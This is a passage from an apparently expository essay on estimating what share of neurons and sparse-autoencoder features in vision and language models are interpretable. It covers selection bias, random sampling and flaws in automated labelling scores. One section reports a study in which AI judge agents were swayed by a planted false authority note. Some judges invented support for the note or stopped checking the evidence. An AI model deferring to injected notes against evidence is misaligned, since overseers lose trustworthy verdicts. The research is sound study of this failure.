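The new photographs came from the extreme ends of each unit's range. Out of 50,000 photographs, the weakly activating one was always among the bottom 20 and the strongly activating one was among the top 110. Borowski and colleagues chose these extremes to measure the best that people could do. But if hand-picked units differ from random ones mainly in the middle of the range, this test would not detect the difference. The average score was 92%, which also left little room for the hand-picked units to do better.

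People can pass the test without knowing what a unit responds to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the test on two other networks, but replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of each unit's ranking. These should have been very little help, yet participants still scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on the other. The weakly activating images were still on the screen, so a participant who saw corn in them could rule out the new photograph that contained corn. Borowski and colleagues also say they were often surprised that participants got the answer right.

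This kind of elimination should help people most with units that are hard to read, since they already do well on the clear ones. It would therefore make hand-picked and random units look more alike than they are.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the test on a much larger scale. They drew 84 random units from each of nine image models, and 30 people answered questions about each unit. With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for every model, and newer and larger models did no better than InceptionV1.

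They then made the task harder for two of the models by taking the new photographs from less extreme parts of the range. The first step was only to the 99th percentile, so the strongly activating photograph still activated the unit more than 99% of the dataset did. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references, and it fell close to chance with synthetic images, which they tried in only one model. A unit's score on the easy version also didn't predict well how much its score would drop. Picking the units with the clearest top examples is therefore not a reliable way to find the units that people understand best over a wider range. Neither study compared hand-picked and random units on the harder task, so nobody knows whether the small gap that Borowski and colleagues found would grow.

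An accuracy of 80% also doesn't mean that 80% of units are readable. Every unit might score 80%. Or 60% of the units might be perfectly clear while people simply guess on the other 40%, since

$$0.6 \times 100\% + 0.4 \times 50\% = 80\%.$$

These two networks would have the same average, but a page of hand-picked units would be a fair sample of the first and a very misleading sample of the second. There is some evidence that real networks resemble the second. According to Colin and colleagues, later work by Zimmermann's group found that differences between models came mainly from a tail of highly uninterpretable units. These units are the least likely to appear in a figure.

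### Fewer than 5% in AlexNet

A study of AlexNet, an older image classifier, had much less encouraging results. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, generated 100 synthetic images meant to strongly activate each unit and arranged them in a grid. Five or six people looked at each grid and said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. The study covered all 256 units in layer conv5 and a random 2,048 of the 4,096 units in the next layer, fc6.

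Only 4.3% of the conv5 units and 3.1% of the fc6 units had grids in which at least 80% of the people saw a common object. Chance probably doesn't explain most of these cases. About 21% of individual answers in each layer were "yes", and if people had answered at that rate regardless of what was in the grid, fewer than 1% of units would have reached 80%.

If 3.1% holds for all of fc6, the layer contains about 127 units that most people would find clear. That is enough to fill a dozen figures with ten units each, even though about 97% of the layer's units fail the test.

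This result may differ from the 92% in InceptionV1 because the studies used different networks and asked different questions. In the study by Borowski and colleagues, a participant could succeed by matching a striped photograph to other striped photographs, even without being able to name anything. Gale and colleagues told their participants to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, a shape or a texture. By that rule, a perfect curve detector would count as uninterpretable, although its label is among the best supported in the field.

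The test also missed many units whose meaning is known. Each unit in AlexNet's output layer learns to respond to one of 1,000 categories, such as goldfinch or eggnog, yet these units passed only 59.3% of the time.

### The butterfly unit

Even a label that fits nearly all of a unit's top images can describe the unit badly. Gale and colleagues' main example is unit 1199 in fc6. Of the 60 photographs that activate it most, 59 show Monarch butterflies. Under one published rule, a unit counts as an object detector if more than 75% of its top 60 images show the same kind of object, so unit 1199 easily qualifies.

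But the collection contains 1,241 Monarch photographs, and the other 1,182 fall below the top 60. Seventy-two of them don't activate the unit at all. Using the top-60 cut-off to find Monarchs would produce almost no false alarms but would miss 95% of the Monarchs.

Lowering the cut-off catches more Monarchs, but it also lets in far more of everything else. To find the best compromise, Gale and colleagues calculated a score called informedness:

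$$\text{informedness} = \text{share of Monarchs above the cut-off} - \text{share of other images above it}.$$

A perfect detector has an informedness of 1 and a useless one has an informedness of 0. Unit 1199 reaches 0.82, but about 99% of the images above the cut-off are not Monarchs, because only about one in 580 of the photographs shows a Monarch. For example, if 94% of Monarchs and 12% of other images exceeded the cut-off, the informedness would be 0.82, but about 1,170 Monarchs would pass along with more than 86,000 other images.

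Gale and colleagues conclude that AlexNet's hidden layers don't contain object detectors. That seems right if a detector is something from whose activation you can infer that the object is there. The unit still has something to do with Monarchs, since in this example a Monarch is about eight times as likely as another image to pass. Gale and colleagues think the unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other categories. If so, the label "Monarch butterfly" is wrong in the same way as "sweater" was for Freiesleben's sweater texture.

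*Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, shows how unusual unit 1199 is. Monarchs make up 95 of its top 100 images, while for the average fc6 unit the most common category makes up only 12% of the top 100. That average somewhat understates the layer's selectivity because the categories are narrow. The dataset has more than a hundred separate breeds of dog, so a unit that responded to every dog would score badly. Even so, a reader who took unit 1199 as typical of fc6 would be very wrong about the other 4,095 units.

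Which units seem clear also depends on the kind of image people look at. When most participants agreed that a unit's grid of synthetic images showed an object, that object matched the category of the unit's most activating photograph in only 34% of cases in conv5 and 23% in fc6. Two researchers picking units from the same layer, one using synthetic images and the other using photographs, might publish quite different figures.

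### Random neurons in newer studies

Some 2026 studies give results for units that were not hand-picked. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) drew 100 random neurons and 100 random sparse autoencoder features from the image model DINOv3. For each one, they generated four realistic images that activate it and asked the language model GPT-5.4 to score how clearly the images shared a concept, from 1 (no shared concept visible) to 4 (very clear). Only 28% of the neurons scored 3 or more, compared with 74% of the features.

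With 100 units of each kind, the true shares could plausibly range from about 20% to 38% for neurons and from 64% to 82% for features. The gap is much too large to be due to chance. The exact percentages are less reliable because they depend heavily on the rater. In another part of the study, four people scored the same images for 100 features, and their averages ranged from 2.31 to 3.57 on the same four-point scale.

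In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tried to build a language model with readable neurons. Only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each of its MLP layers can be active at a time, which pushes each neuron to specialise. They drew 100 random neurons from this model and 100 from an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. A language model described each neuron from its top examples, then used the description to sort 20 new pieces of text into those that activate the neuron and those that don't. It was right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model's neurons and 60.5% for the ordinary model's, compared with 50% for guessing.

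The researchers themselves also looked at 20 random neurons from the sparse model and found a specific concept in every one, such as planning verbs, loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story. This is much better evidence than 20 chosen neurons would be. Even so, 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true share as low as about 83% of the model's neurons. Korznikov and colleagues were also judging their own model, which was trained only on short children's stories, leaving fewer things for a neuron to respond to.

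Another approach is to check whether a neuron has a definable function before labeling it. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) first discard neurons whose strongest activations aren't much higher than their typical ones. They group the top images of each remaining neuron by similarity, propose labels for each group, and use an image generator to draw each label. A label does well if the new images push the neuron into the top 1% of its normal range. For one neuron, the top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Only 26% of the generated beards activated it that strongly, compared with 98% of the curly coats.

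This is a good way to catch a wrong label, because the generated images aren't from the set that suggested the label. On the image classifier ResNet-50, the average success rate was 86%, against 58% for the best competing method. However, Ji and colleagues calculated the 86% after dropping every label that scored below the initial average. Suppose five labels score 10%, 30%, 50%, 80% and 90%. Their average is 52%, but the two above it average 85%. Without the verification step, Ji and colleagues' method scores 73%. They don't report what share of neurons end up with a label that passes, so the 86% can't be used to estimate how many of the network's neurons are readable.

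### The published figures side by side

Some of these studies report the share of units that meet a criterion, and others report only an average score.

| Study | Units | How the researchers chose them | Criterion | Share that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gale and colleagues | AlexNet, conv5 | All 256 | At least 80% of people see a common object in synthetic images | 4.3% |
| Gale and colleagues | AlexNet, fc6 | 2,048 of 4,096 at random | The same | 3.1% |
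| Gale and colleagues | AlexNet, output layer | 995 of 1,000 | The same | 59.3% |
| Zhou and colleagues | DINOv3 neurons | 100 at random | GPT-5.4 gives generated images at least 3 out of 4 | 28% |
| Zhou and colleagues | DINOv3 sparse autoencoder features | 100 at random | The same | 74% |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Neurons of the sparse language model | 20 at random | The researchers see one concept in the top examples | 100% |
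| Korznikov and colleagues | Neurons of the ordinary language model | 100 at random | A machine-written label predicts activation on new text | None given; average accuracy 60.5% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | Nine image models | 84 per model, choosing a random layer and then a random unit | People pick the more strongly activating of two photographs | None given; average accuracy about 80% |
| Ji and colleagues | ResNet-50, second-to-last layer | Neurons and labels that pass the filters | Images generated from the label activate the neuron strongly | None given; average success 86% |

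The shares run from 3% to 100%, but a large part of that spread comes from differences in the criteria, so the shares don't rank the networks. In the AlexNet study, the same answers would give 21% instead of 3% for fc6 if each unit had had only one reader. Two studies also use "80%" differently. Gale and colleagues use it for the share of people who see an object, and Elhage and colleagues use it for the share of a neuron's strongest firings that fit one rule.

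Borowski and colleagues found that people do better with photographs than with synthetic images, so the AlexNet figures might well have been higher if the grids had contained photographs.

Some of the differences are real. The comparisons of 28% with 74% and of 60.5% with 86.6% each use one procedure on two kinds of unit, so a lenient criterion would affect both kinds. They are good evidence that sparse autoencoder features in DINOv3 are easier to read than its neurons, and that forcing a small language model to be sparse makes its neurons easier to describe. They are much weaker evidence on whether neurons in DINOv3 are easier to read than neurons in AlexNet.

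### Which units belong in the denominator

Researchers who sample at random still have to decide what to sample from. Zimmermann and colleagues choose a random layer first because later layers usually have more units and would otherwise dominate the sample. This is reasonable, but it gives every layer equal weight, so the result can be far from the average across all units. For example, if a network had 100 units in one layer, 80% of them readable, and 900 in another, 20% of them readable, sampling by layer would give 50%, while sampling from all 1,000 units would give 26%.

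Colin and colleagues choose the three sparse autoencoder features that matter most to a model's decision on each of 559 images, after excluding features that are active on more than 10% of image patches. Their results therefore describe influential features. Those results may be more useful to someone who wants to understand the model's decisions, but they can't be used as an estimate for all the features.

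The share of readable neurons also depends on whether the total includes dead neurons, which almost never activate. In the sparse model that Korznikov and colleagues studied most closely, 3.5% of neurons were dead. In a wider version with the same limit of eight active neurons, 22.9% were dead. If 80% of the other neurons in that version were readable, they would make up only 62% of all its neurons.

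The choice of dataset can also unintentionally change which features are counted. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) tested automatic labelling with different text corpora and found that the corpus affected which features could be scored. For example, a feature for legal language may have too few examples in a collection of children's stories, so it is left out of the count instead of being counted as a failure. The effect in that study was small, but two groups studying the same model could still report shares of different sets of features.

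### What would make two figures comparable

At a minimum, a study should report which units it sampled from, how it drew them, how many it dropped and why, and what a unit had to do to pass. It should also measure the two ways in which its readers can be wrong. Let $f$ be the share of meaningless units that they pass by mistake, and $h$ the share of meaningful units that they correctly pass. Then

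$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{observed share} - f}{h - f}.$$

Suppose readers judge 60% of a random sample of neurons interpretable. If they also pass 33% of random sets and recognise 95% of units with known meanings, the true share of interpretable neurons is about 44%. If they had passed 35% of the sample, the true share would be about 3%, even though "a third of the neurons are interpretable" sounds substantial.

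Researchers can estimate $f$ with a null comparison. They can have readers judge random sets mixed in with the real ones or, when a formula does the scoring, sometimes calculate what chance alone would produce, as Knauer and Rodner did for neurons in TabPFN. Estimating $h$ is harder because it requires units whose meanings are already known. These could be output units or neurons that researchers have studied as closely as the curve detectors, although both may be easier to interpret than a typical unit.

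The AlexNet study contains enough information for a rough correction. Its output units give an $h$ of 59.3%, and chance agreement gives an $f$ of just under 1%. The corrected shares are about 6% for conv5 and 4% for fc6, so the test's misses don't explain why so few units passed, unless hidden units are much harder than output units to capture in synthetic images. The correction doesn't account for units that respond clearly to a texture or a curve. To count those, Gale and colleagues would have had to ask their participants a different question.

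## Do machine labellers and automatic scores remove the bias?

One person spending two minutes per neuron would need about five years of full-time work to read the top examples for all 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to do this instead. Cammarata, who had earlier spent months studying ten curve detectors, came up with the idea.

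Having a machine label every unit prevents cherry-picking of units, because nobody has to choose which ones to show and anyone can count the failures. The machine can still find patterns that aren't there (apophenia), because it starts from a short list of top examples. Its labels therefore need a check that doesn't depend on somebody finding them plausible.

### Explain, then simulate

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure that Bills and colleagues used for each neuron.

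1. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text and kept the 20 that activated the neuron most.
2. GPT-4 received top-activating text with the activation of each token, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
3. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, received the explanation and some text without activations, and predicted the neuron's activation on every token.
4. The researchers compared the predictions with the real activations.

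The score is the correlation between the two. If $a_i$ is the real activation on token $i$ and $s_i$ is the simulated one, with averages $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{s}$, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(s_i - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}}.$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron, and 0 means they are no help. Bills and colleagues also tried putting the simulated activations into GPT-2 XL to see how much its output changed. This is a better test of whether the label describes what the neuron does for the model, but it took too much computation to use widely.

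Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a small random sample reveals little about them. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored labels on a "top-and-random" set, which mixes strongly activating texts with random ones. This made scoring practical but brought back some of the bias toward strongly activating texts. The contracts and knitting patterns that weakly activate the imaginary "sailing" neuron would rarely appear in the set.

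The scores were still low. Neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147, so the simulated activations accounted for about 2% of the variation in the real ones. Scores fell in later layers, and fell sharply when the researchers labelled neurons in larger models. OpenAI's announcement, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, acknowledges that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did.

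These poor results are evidence for using the method to estimate prevalence, since hand-picked neurons would never have revealed them. Most of Wason's students never tested their number rules against possible counterexamples. OpenAI also reports that scores improved when GPT-4 had to think of possible counterexamples and revise its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

Bills and colleagues also looked for directions that would be easier to explain than neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 label it, adjusted the direction to fit the label better, and repeated. The directions they found in layer 10 had an average score of 0.718, and only about 1.5% of neurons scored higher. But the search selects directions that match a description, so it should find describable directions whether or not the model uses them.

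A high score was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited the labels and called their findings "inauspicious", even for the top 0.6% of neurons (roughly 1,800), which counted as well explained. According to Atkinson and Feucht, Huang and colleagues also criticized many of the best-scoring explanations as extremely vague.

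### Yes-or-no tests

Simulation needs a predicted number for every token, which makes it slow. Researchers who label sparse autoencoder features now mostly use two cheaper tests, which Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, describes. In detection, a language model reads a label and a piece of text and decides whether anything in the text fits the label. In fuzzing, the text has some tokens marked, and the model decides whether the marked tokens fit. Guessing gives an average score of 0.5 on the usual measure:

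$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of activating texts accepted} + \text{share of other texts rejected}\right).$$

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, stores the results of many fuzzing runs. Researchers use such scores to compare labelling methods and kinds of autoencoder, so a flaw in the score can affect which methods the field adopts.

Automated labelling doesn't always cover every unit. MAIA, which Tamar Rott Shaham, Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues developed at MIT, is an agent that runs its own experiments on a unit before labelling it. For *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues paid about $65 to have it label 100 neurons in one image network and $116 for 100 in another. At those rates, labelling a sparse autoencoder with 73,728 features would cost between $48,000 and $86,000. *AnyBottle*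 (2026) treats MAIA as impractical for dictionaries of thousands of features but affordable once a selection step has left only a handful. That is a sensible use of money, but the labels then describe only the selected features, and a person or program has still chosen them.

### An agent that confirms its first guess

Given an image neuron, MAIA can look up the photographs that activate it most, generate new images, edit existing ones, and plan the next experiment based on the results. If the top photographs all show dogs on grass, MAIA can generate images of a dog on a beach and of an empty lawn, which a person reading a sorted list can't do. For artificial neurons whose meaning the researchers knew, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's labels to those of MILAN, a simpler method, and slightly preferred them to labels written by people.

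Even so, MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, a news article from the laboratory, reports that MAIA "sometimes incorrectly confirms its initial hypothesis" and sometimes draws conclusions from very little evidence. The article doesn't give a rate for either fault. To address the first, the researchers had a separate copy of the language model describe the images, so that the copy that formed the hypothesis doesn't also report the results.

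Agents other than MAIA also show confirmation bias. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied agents that can use tools to judge whether another agent has completed a task. The researchers added a false note, supposedly from an authority, about what an earlier screening had found. In the worst case among four judges and five datasets, the note overturned 40% of the verdicts that the judge got right without it. Some judges checked the evidence, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Others invented support for the note, or stopped checking at the first sign that it was correct. Simple countermeasures reduced the effect but never removed it.

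A note from an authority is different from a hypothesis that the agent formed itself, and none of these judges was labelling neurons. But the study gives reason to doubt that access to experiments removes the bias. An agent that stops at the first result that agrees with its hypothesis would label a neuron "dogs on grass" after generating just two images of dogs on lawns.

The direct machine version of the BERT experiment would give a labeller ten unrelated texts and count how often it declines to name a theme. The closest result comes from a study of untrained networks, where a noise control produced features with no consistent connection to particular words. A language model still had to explain these features, and its explanations were almost useless for predicting which tokens activated them. Scoring can therefore expose invented themes like these, but it is much less effective at identifying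 which real patterns a network has learned.

### Readable features in untrained networks

For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used each model in several states:

- the ordinary trained model
- a copy with every weight replaced by random numbers of similar size
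- a copy with random layers but the original embeddings
- the model as it was before any training
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers in place of the embedding each time a token appeared

The researchers drew 100 features at random from each autoencoder and used Llama 3.1 70B to label them and complete the fuzzing test. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was clearer in the smallest models.

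The control shows that the scorer didn't accept just any label. In all the other versions, each token has a fixed embedding, even in those where the embedding is just random numbers. An autoencoder can therefore learn single-token features like the "lat" one, and "activates on the token 'lat'" is a correct label that is easy to test.

Random layers needn't destroy this sort of structure. If an input $x$ is a mixture of a few components, $x = Dz$, where $D$ holds the components and most entries of $z$ are zero, then multiplying it by random weights $W$ gives

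$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

Multiplication produces a mixture of the same few components, pointing in different directions. Real layers do more than multiply, but Heap and colleagues found in small artificial examples that random networks can preserve this structure or make it more pronounced. They did not determine which effect matters more in the language models.

They could still tell the networks apart by looking at how many different tokens each feature responds to. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

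$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

A feature that activates only on "lat" has entropy 0, and one that activates equally on eight tokens has entropy 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features depend less on particular words. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way. But a feature can have high entropy without being abstract, for example if it responds to eight unrelated words.

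Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control in 2023 for *Towards Monosemanticity*, using a one-layer model with random weights. Many of the features each responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others activated on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable material such as code, and the researchers couldn't find interpretations that made much sense. They concluded that training had given the model a richer structure than the text alone would produce. Automatic scores also separated their random and trained models well, which fits what Heap and colleagues later saw in the smallest Pythia models.

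Defenders of sparse autoencoders have replied that the scores are at fault. Single-token features are the easiest to explain, so a dictionary full of them will get a high average, while a feature that tracks sarcasm, for example, will score lower because sarcasm is hard to judge. This is a good defence of sparse autoencoders, and Heap and colleagues say they haven't shown that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. But accepting it means no longer using the average score as evidence that the features are interesting, which is how many papers had used it.

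### Autoencoders that stay close to random

A complementary test keeps the trained language model and randomises the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a team that includes the three builders of the sparse language model with eight active neurons per layer, did this mainly with the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B. In an autoencoder, the encoder determines which texts activate a feature, and the decoder gives the direction that the feature adds when it is active. They made three restricted versions:

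- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay at their random starting values.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but only while their cosine similarity with the starting values (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) is at least 0.8.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder can learn.

GPT-4o-mini wrote labels for 200 features drawn from each version, using up to 15 top examples per feature. Another copy then used each label to predict which of 100 new texts activated the feature; half of them did. The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen version scored 0.87 (or 0.88 for the architecture highlighted in the paper's results section).

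That looks like a devastating result, but "soft-frozen" is a long way from random. Each direction can take the form

$$d = 0.8u + 0.6v,$$

where $u$ is the random starting direction and $v$ is any direction perpendicular to it that training finds useful. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 positions in its residual stream, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. A value of 0.6 is almost thirty times that. The encoder was also free to learn, and the test asks only which texts activate a feature, which is the encoder's job.

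The frozen encoder is a stricter null for labels, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. So learning which texts a feature should respond to makes the feature much more readable, and the score reflects the difference. Some features were readable even without that learning, probably for the same reason that random directions in BERT led to readable sentences.

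Korznikov and colleagues also read the best-scoring features from the restricted versions and found labels such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". They say that these examples are selected, so the examples are evidence only that some such features exist.

Their most troubling experiment involved no labels. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features and trained autoencoders to recover those features. In the simplest setting, a common design called BatchTopK found only three of them, yet accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations. Another design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs between 7% and 9%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations reasonably well with mostly the wrong features, and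 researchers studying real activations have no list of the right features to check against.

Korznikov and colleagues describe this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". That seems fair. A new autoencoder that clearly beat all three restricted versions would have stronger evidence for it than one with a high score and no comparison.

### Testing the scores

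A test set in which half the texts activate the feature can hide the problem that the AlexNet butterfly unit had. If a feature is active on 100 of 100,000 ordinary texts, and a scorer using its label correctly classifies 90% of the active texts and 90% of the inactive ones, fewer than 1% of the texts it classifies as active will activate the feature.

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests for scores of this kind. Both start with a correct label and the list of inputs it applies to. The missing-labels test randomly removes about half of those inputs to simulate a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test roughly doubles the list by adding random inputs to simulate a label that is too broad. A reliable score should fall noticeably in both tests.

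Some automatic scores don't remove the bias, as the feature that is active on 100 of 100,000 texts shows. In this table, the right label fits exactly those 100 texts, the broad label fits those 100 and 100 others, and the narrow label fits only 50 of the original 100.

| Score | Right label | Too broad | Too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of activating texts that fit the label | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
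| Share of texts fitting the label that activate the feature | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.75 |
| F1 (combines the first two) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation over all the texts | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Human raters measure the quantity in the first row when they check a label against a unit's top examples, and it can't fall when a label is too broad. Balanced accuracy hardly falls either, because 100 mistakes are very few among 99,900 inactive texts. Detection and fuzzing scores are usually balanced accuracies, as are the 0.87 and 0.90 in the comparison.

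Correlation works well over all the texts, but not on a top-and-random set. If that set has 25 top texts and 25 random ones, it has only about a 2.5% chance of containing any of the 100 wrongly included texts. When Oikarinen and colleagues ran the extra-labels test on real units, ordinary correlation fell for more than 99% of them, while the top-and-random version fell for only 60%. They think this explains why labels from the 2023 OpenAI study could score very high but do relatively badly on F1 in Huang and colleagues' audit.

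Five of the 18 scores tested passed both checks: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the overlap score used in network dissection, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Passing is a minimum requirement, and even these five can't distinguish "sweater" from "sweater texture" if every photograph fits both labels.

MAIA's developers evaluated its labels with a method that has the opposite weakness. They had GPT-4 write prompts for images that fit a label and images that don't, then compared the neuron's average activation on the two sets. Oikarinen and colleagues consider this similar to a score that often fails to detect overly narrow labels. If a neuron responds to all cats and the label is "black cats", every generated black cat will activate it and the label will score well. Most of Wason's students made the same mistake by testing rules that were too narrow on examples that fit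 them.

Machine-written labels look much worse when the score used to judge them passes the checks. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two image networks. For each neuron, crowdworkers marked which of 180 images a label described, with three raters per image. Having crowdworkers check all 50,000 images would have cost about $600 per label. Choosing the most informative images, then correcting mathematically for that choice, cut the cost to $2.16. The best method's labels had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the neurons' activations, so they accounted for roughly 4% of the variation.

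MAIA and another method based on language models did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this partly to the language models' focus on the strongest examples, which makes the labels too specific, and partly to quality that varies a lot from neuron to neuron. The winning method, Linear Explanations, fits its labels to the whole activation range. Two members of the team had invented it, and it uses SigLIP, the image model that also helped choose the images and interpret the raters' answers. But it also came first in the study's 2025 version when the analysis used only the human ratings, so the SigLIP connection probably doesn't explain its lead.

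The labels may still be meaningful despite the correlation of 0.2. The raters made mistakes about 23% of the time, and each label could name only one concept, which is a severe limit for a polysemantic neuron. In the 2025 version's automatic evaluation, the best labels that combined several concepts scored higher than the best single-concept labels. Language models may also do better with sparse autoencoder features, which are supposed to have one meaning each. Still, someone who knew only one of the tested labels would predict very poorly how strongly its neuron responds to an ordinary photograph.

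Automatic scoring also makes it easy to write many labels and keep the best, as Choi and colleagues did in 2024 to train a labelling model. If 20 labels each have a true accuracy of 0.80 and the researcher scores each on a separate set of 100 texts, the highest score will average about 0.87 by luck alone. Bennett and colleagues warned about the same inflation in brain scans, and scoring the chosen label on new texts removes it here too.

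### High scores without the label

An automatic score is supposed to measure whether the label describes the unit, so it should be impossible to score well without using the label. Chen tested this on Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. In 1,001 runs, the language models doing the scoring averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.838. A rule that only counted the marked tokens, ignoring both the label and the text, reached 0.969.

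The rule works because of how the software builds the examples. In texts that activate the feature, it marks only the tokens with fairly strong activations, an average of 1.9 per text. In the other texts, it marks as many tokens as have any activation in a typical activating text, which is 3.6. Anyone who knows how many tokens are marked in the inactive texts can nearly always tell the two kinds of text apart. Chen's rule had that number, but in a preregistered test on 500 new features, a version that worked it out from the marks in each run still scored 0.902, against 0.844 for the language models. That version's result was inconclusive on a much smaller set of runs for Gemma.

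The 2023 OpenAI data has a similar flaw. Its files list each neuron's five top-activating texts first, and a rule that predicts activation only on those five scores 0.227 on a sample of 400 neurons. GPT-4's simulator, which was given the labels but not the order of the texts, scored 0.160.

None of this proves that the language models were counting marks. When Chen rebuilt the examples so that both kinds of text had the same pattern of marks, the counting rule dropped to chance, but Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, scored almost exactly the same as before. It was apparently using the label, or at least something other than the number of marks.

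A more direct check is to give the scorer the wrong label. Chen did this with Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, using new pieces of text cut so that Jev could not guess the most strongly activating token from its position. Jev's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it had the right labels, and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled between features. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the correlation fell from 0.194 to 0.019. Automatic scorers can therefore get real information from a label, though neither model's correlation was high even with the right labels.

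Chen adds that the published rankings of features and autoencoders have not been shown to be wrong. If a flaw raises every score by about the same amount, the order stays the same. In a test on 49 features, Jev's scores on flawed and clean examples gave fairly similar rankings (correlation 0.732). That test used only one scorer and one autoencoder and might have missed a moderate effect, so the rankings could still be wrong in places.

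Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about a label only if it beats every simple rule that ignores the label, and stops beating them when the labels are shuffled. Both comparisons take little extra work because they reuse the same texts. By this standard, the 0.838 on Neuronpedia provides very little evidence about the labels, while a correlation of 0.331 on the clean texts is decent evidence that they contain something true.

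## What random sampling and blind rating can establish

If researchers pick units because they look clean, even a perfect judge of those units can't tell what share of the layer is interpretable. Random sampling prevents this selection. Blind rating hides which model each unit comes from, so raters can't favor the model they hope will do better. Elhage and colleagues used both methods in *Softmax Linear Units*.

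### Sixty neurons from each model

The aim was to build a language model whose neurons are easier to read. In an ordinary MLP layer, each neuron's value passes through a function that ignores the other neurons. Elhage and colleagues replaced this function with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

Softmax turns the layer's values into shares that add up to 1, with nearly all of the total going to the largest values. Multiplying each value by its share turns 4, 1, 4 and 1 into roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0. A concept spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its strength, while a concept on a single neuron keeps almost all of its strength. This should lead the model to represent more concepts with a single neuron each.

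The team trained an ordinary model and a SoLU model at each of five sizes, from one layer to 64 layers (50 billion parameters), and drew 60 neurons at random from each of the ten models. Three team members rated the neurons in shuffled order without knowing which model each came from. They spent one to two minutes on each neuron and applied the 80% rule to its strongest firings.

At the four smaller sizes, about 35% of the ordinary neurons and 60% of the SoLU neurons passed. In the 64-layer models, 33% and 42% did. The neurons were sampled at random, so these percentages are estimates for whole models. Because the rating was blind, the raters' hopes for SoLU are unlikely to explain the gap.

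### How much 60 neurons can show

If a share $p$ of a random sample of $n$ neurons passes, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 60 neurons and a share of 35%, that is 12 percentage points either way, so the true share in any one model could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 47%. A gap between two models has a wider margin because both shares are uncertain:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}.$$

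| SoLU against ordinary neurons | Neurons of each kind | Gap (points) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four smaller sizes | 60 | 25 | ±17 |
| The four smaller sizes together | 240 | 25 | ±9 |
| 64 layers | 60 | 9 | ±17 |

The gap at the smaller sizes is far too large to be due to chance. In the largest model, the effect of SoLU could have been anywhere from 8 points worse to 26 points better.

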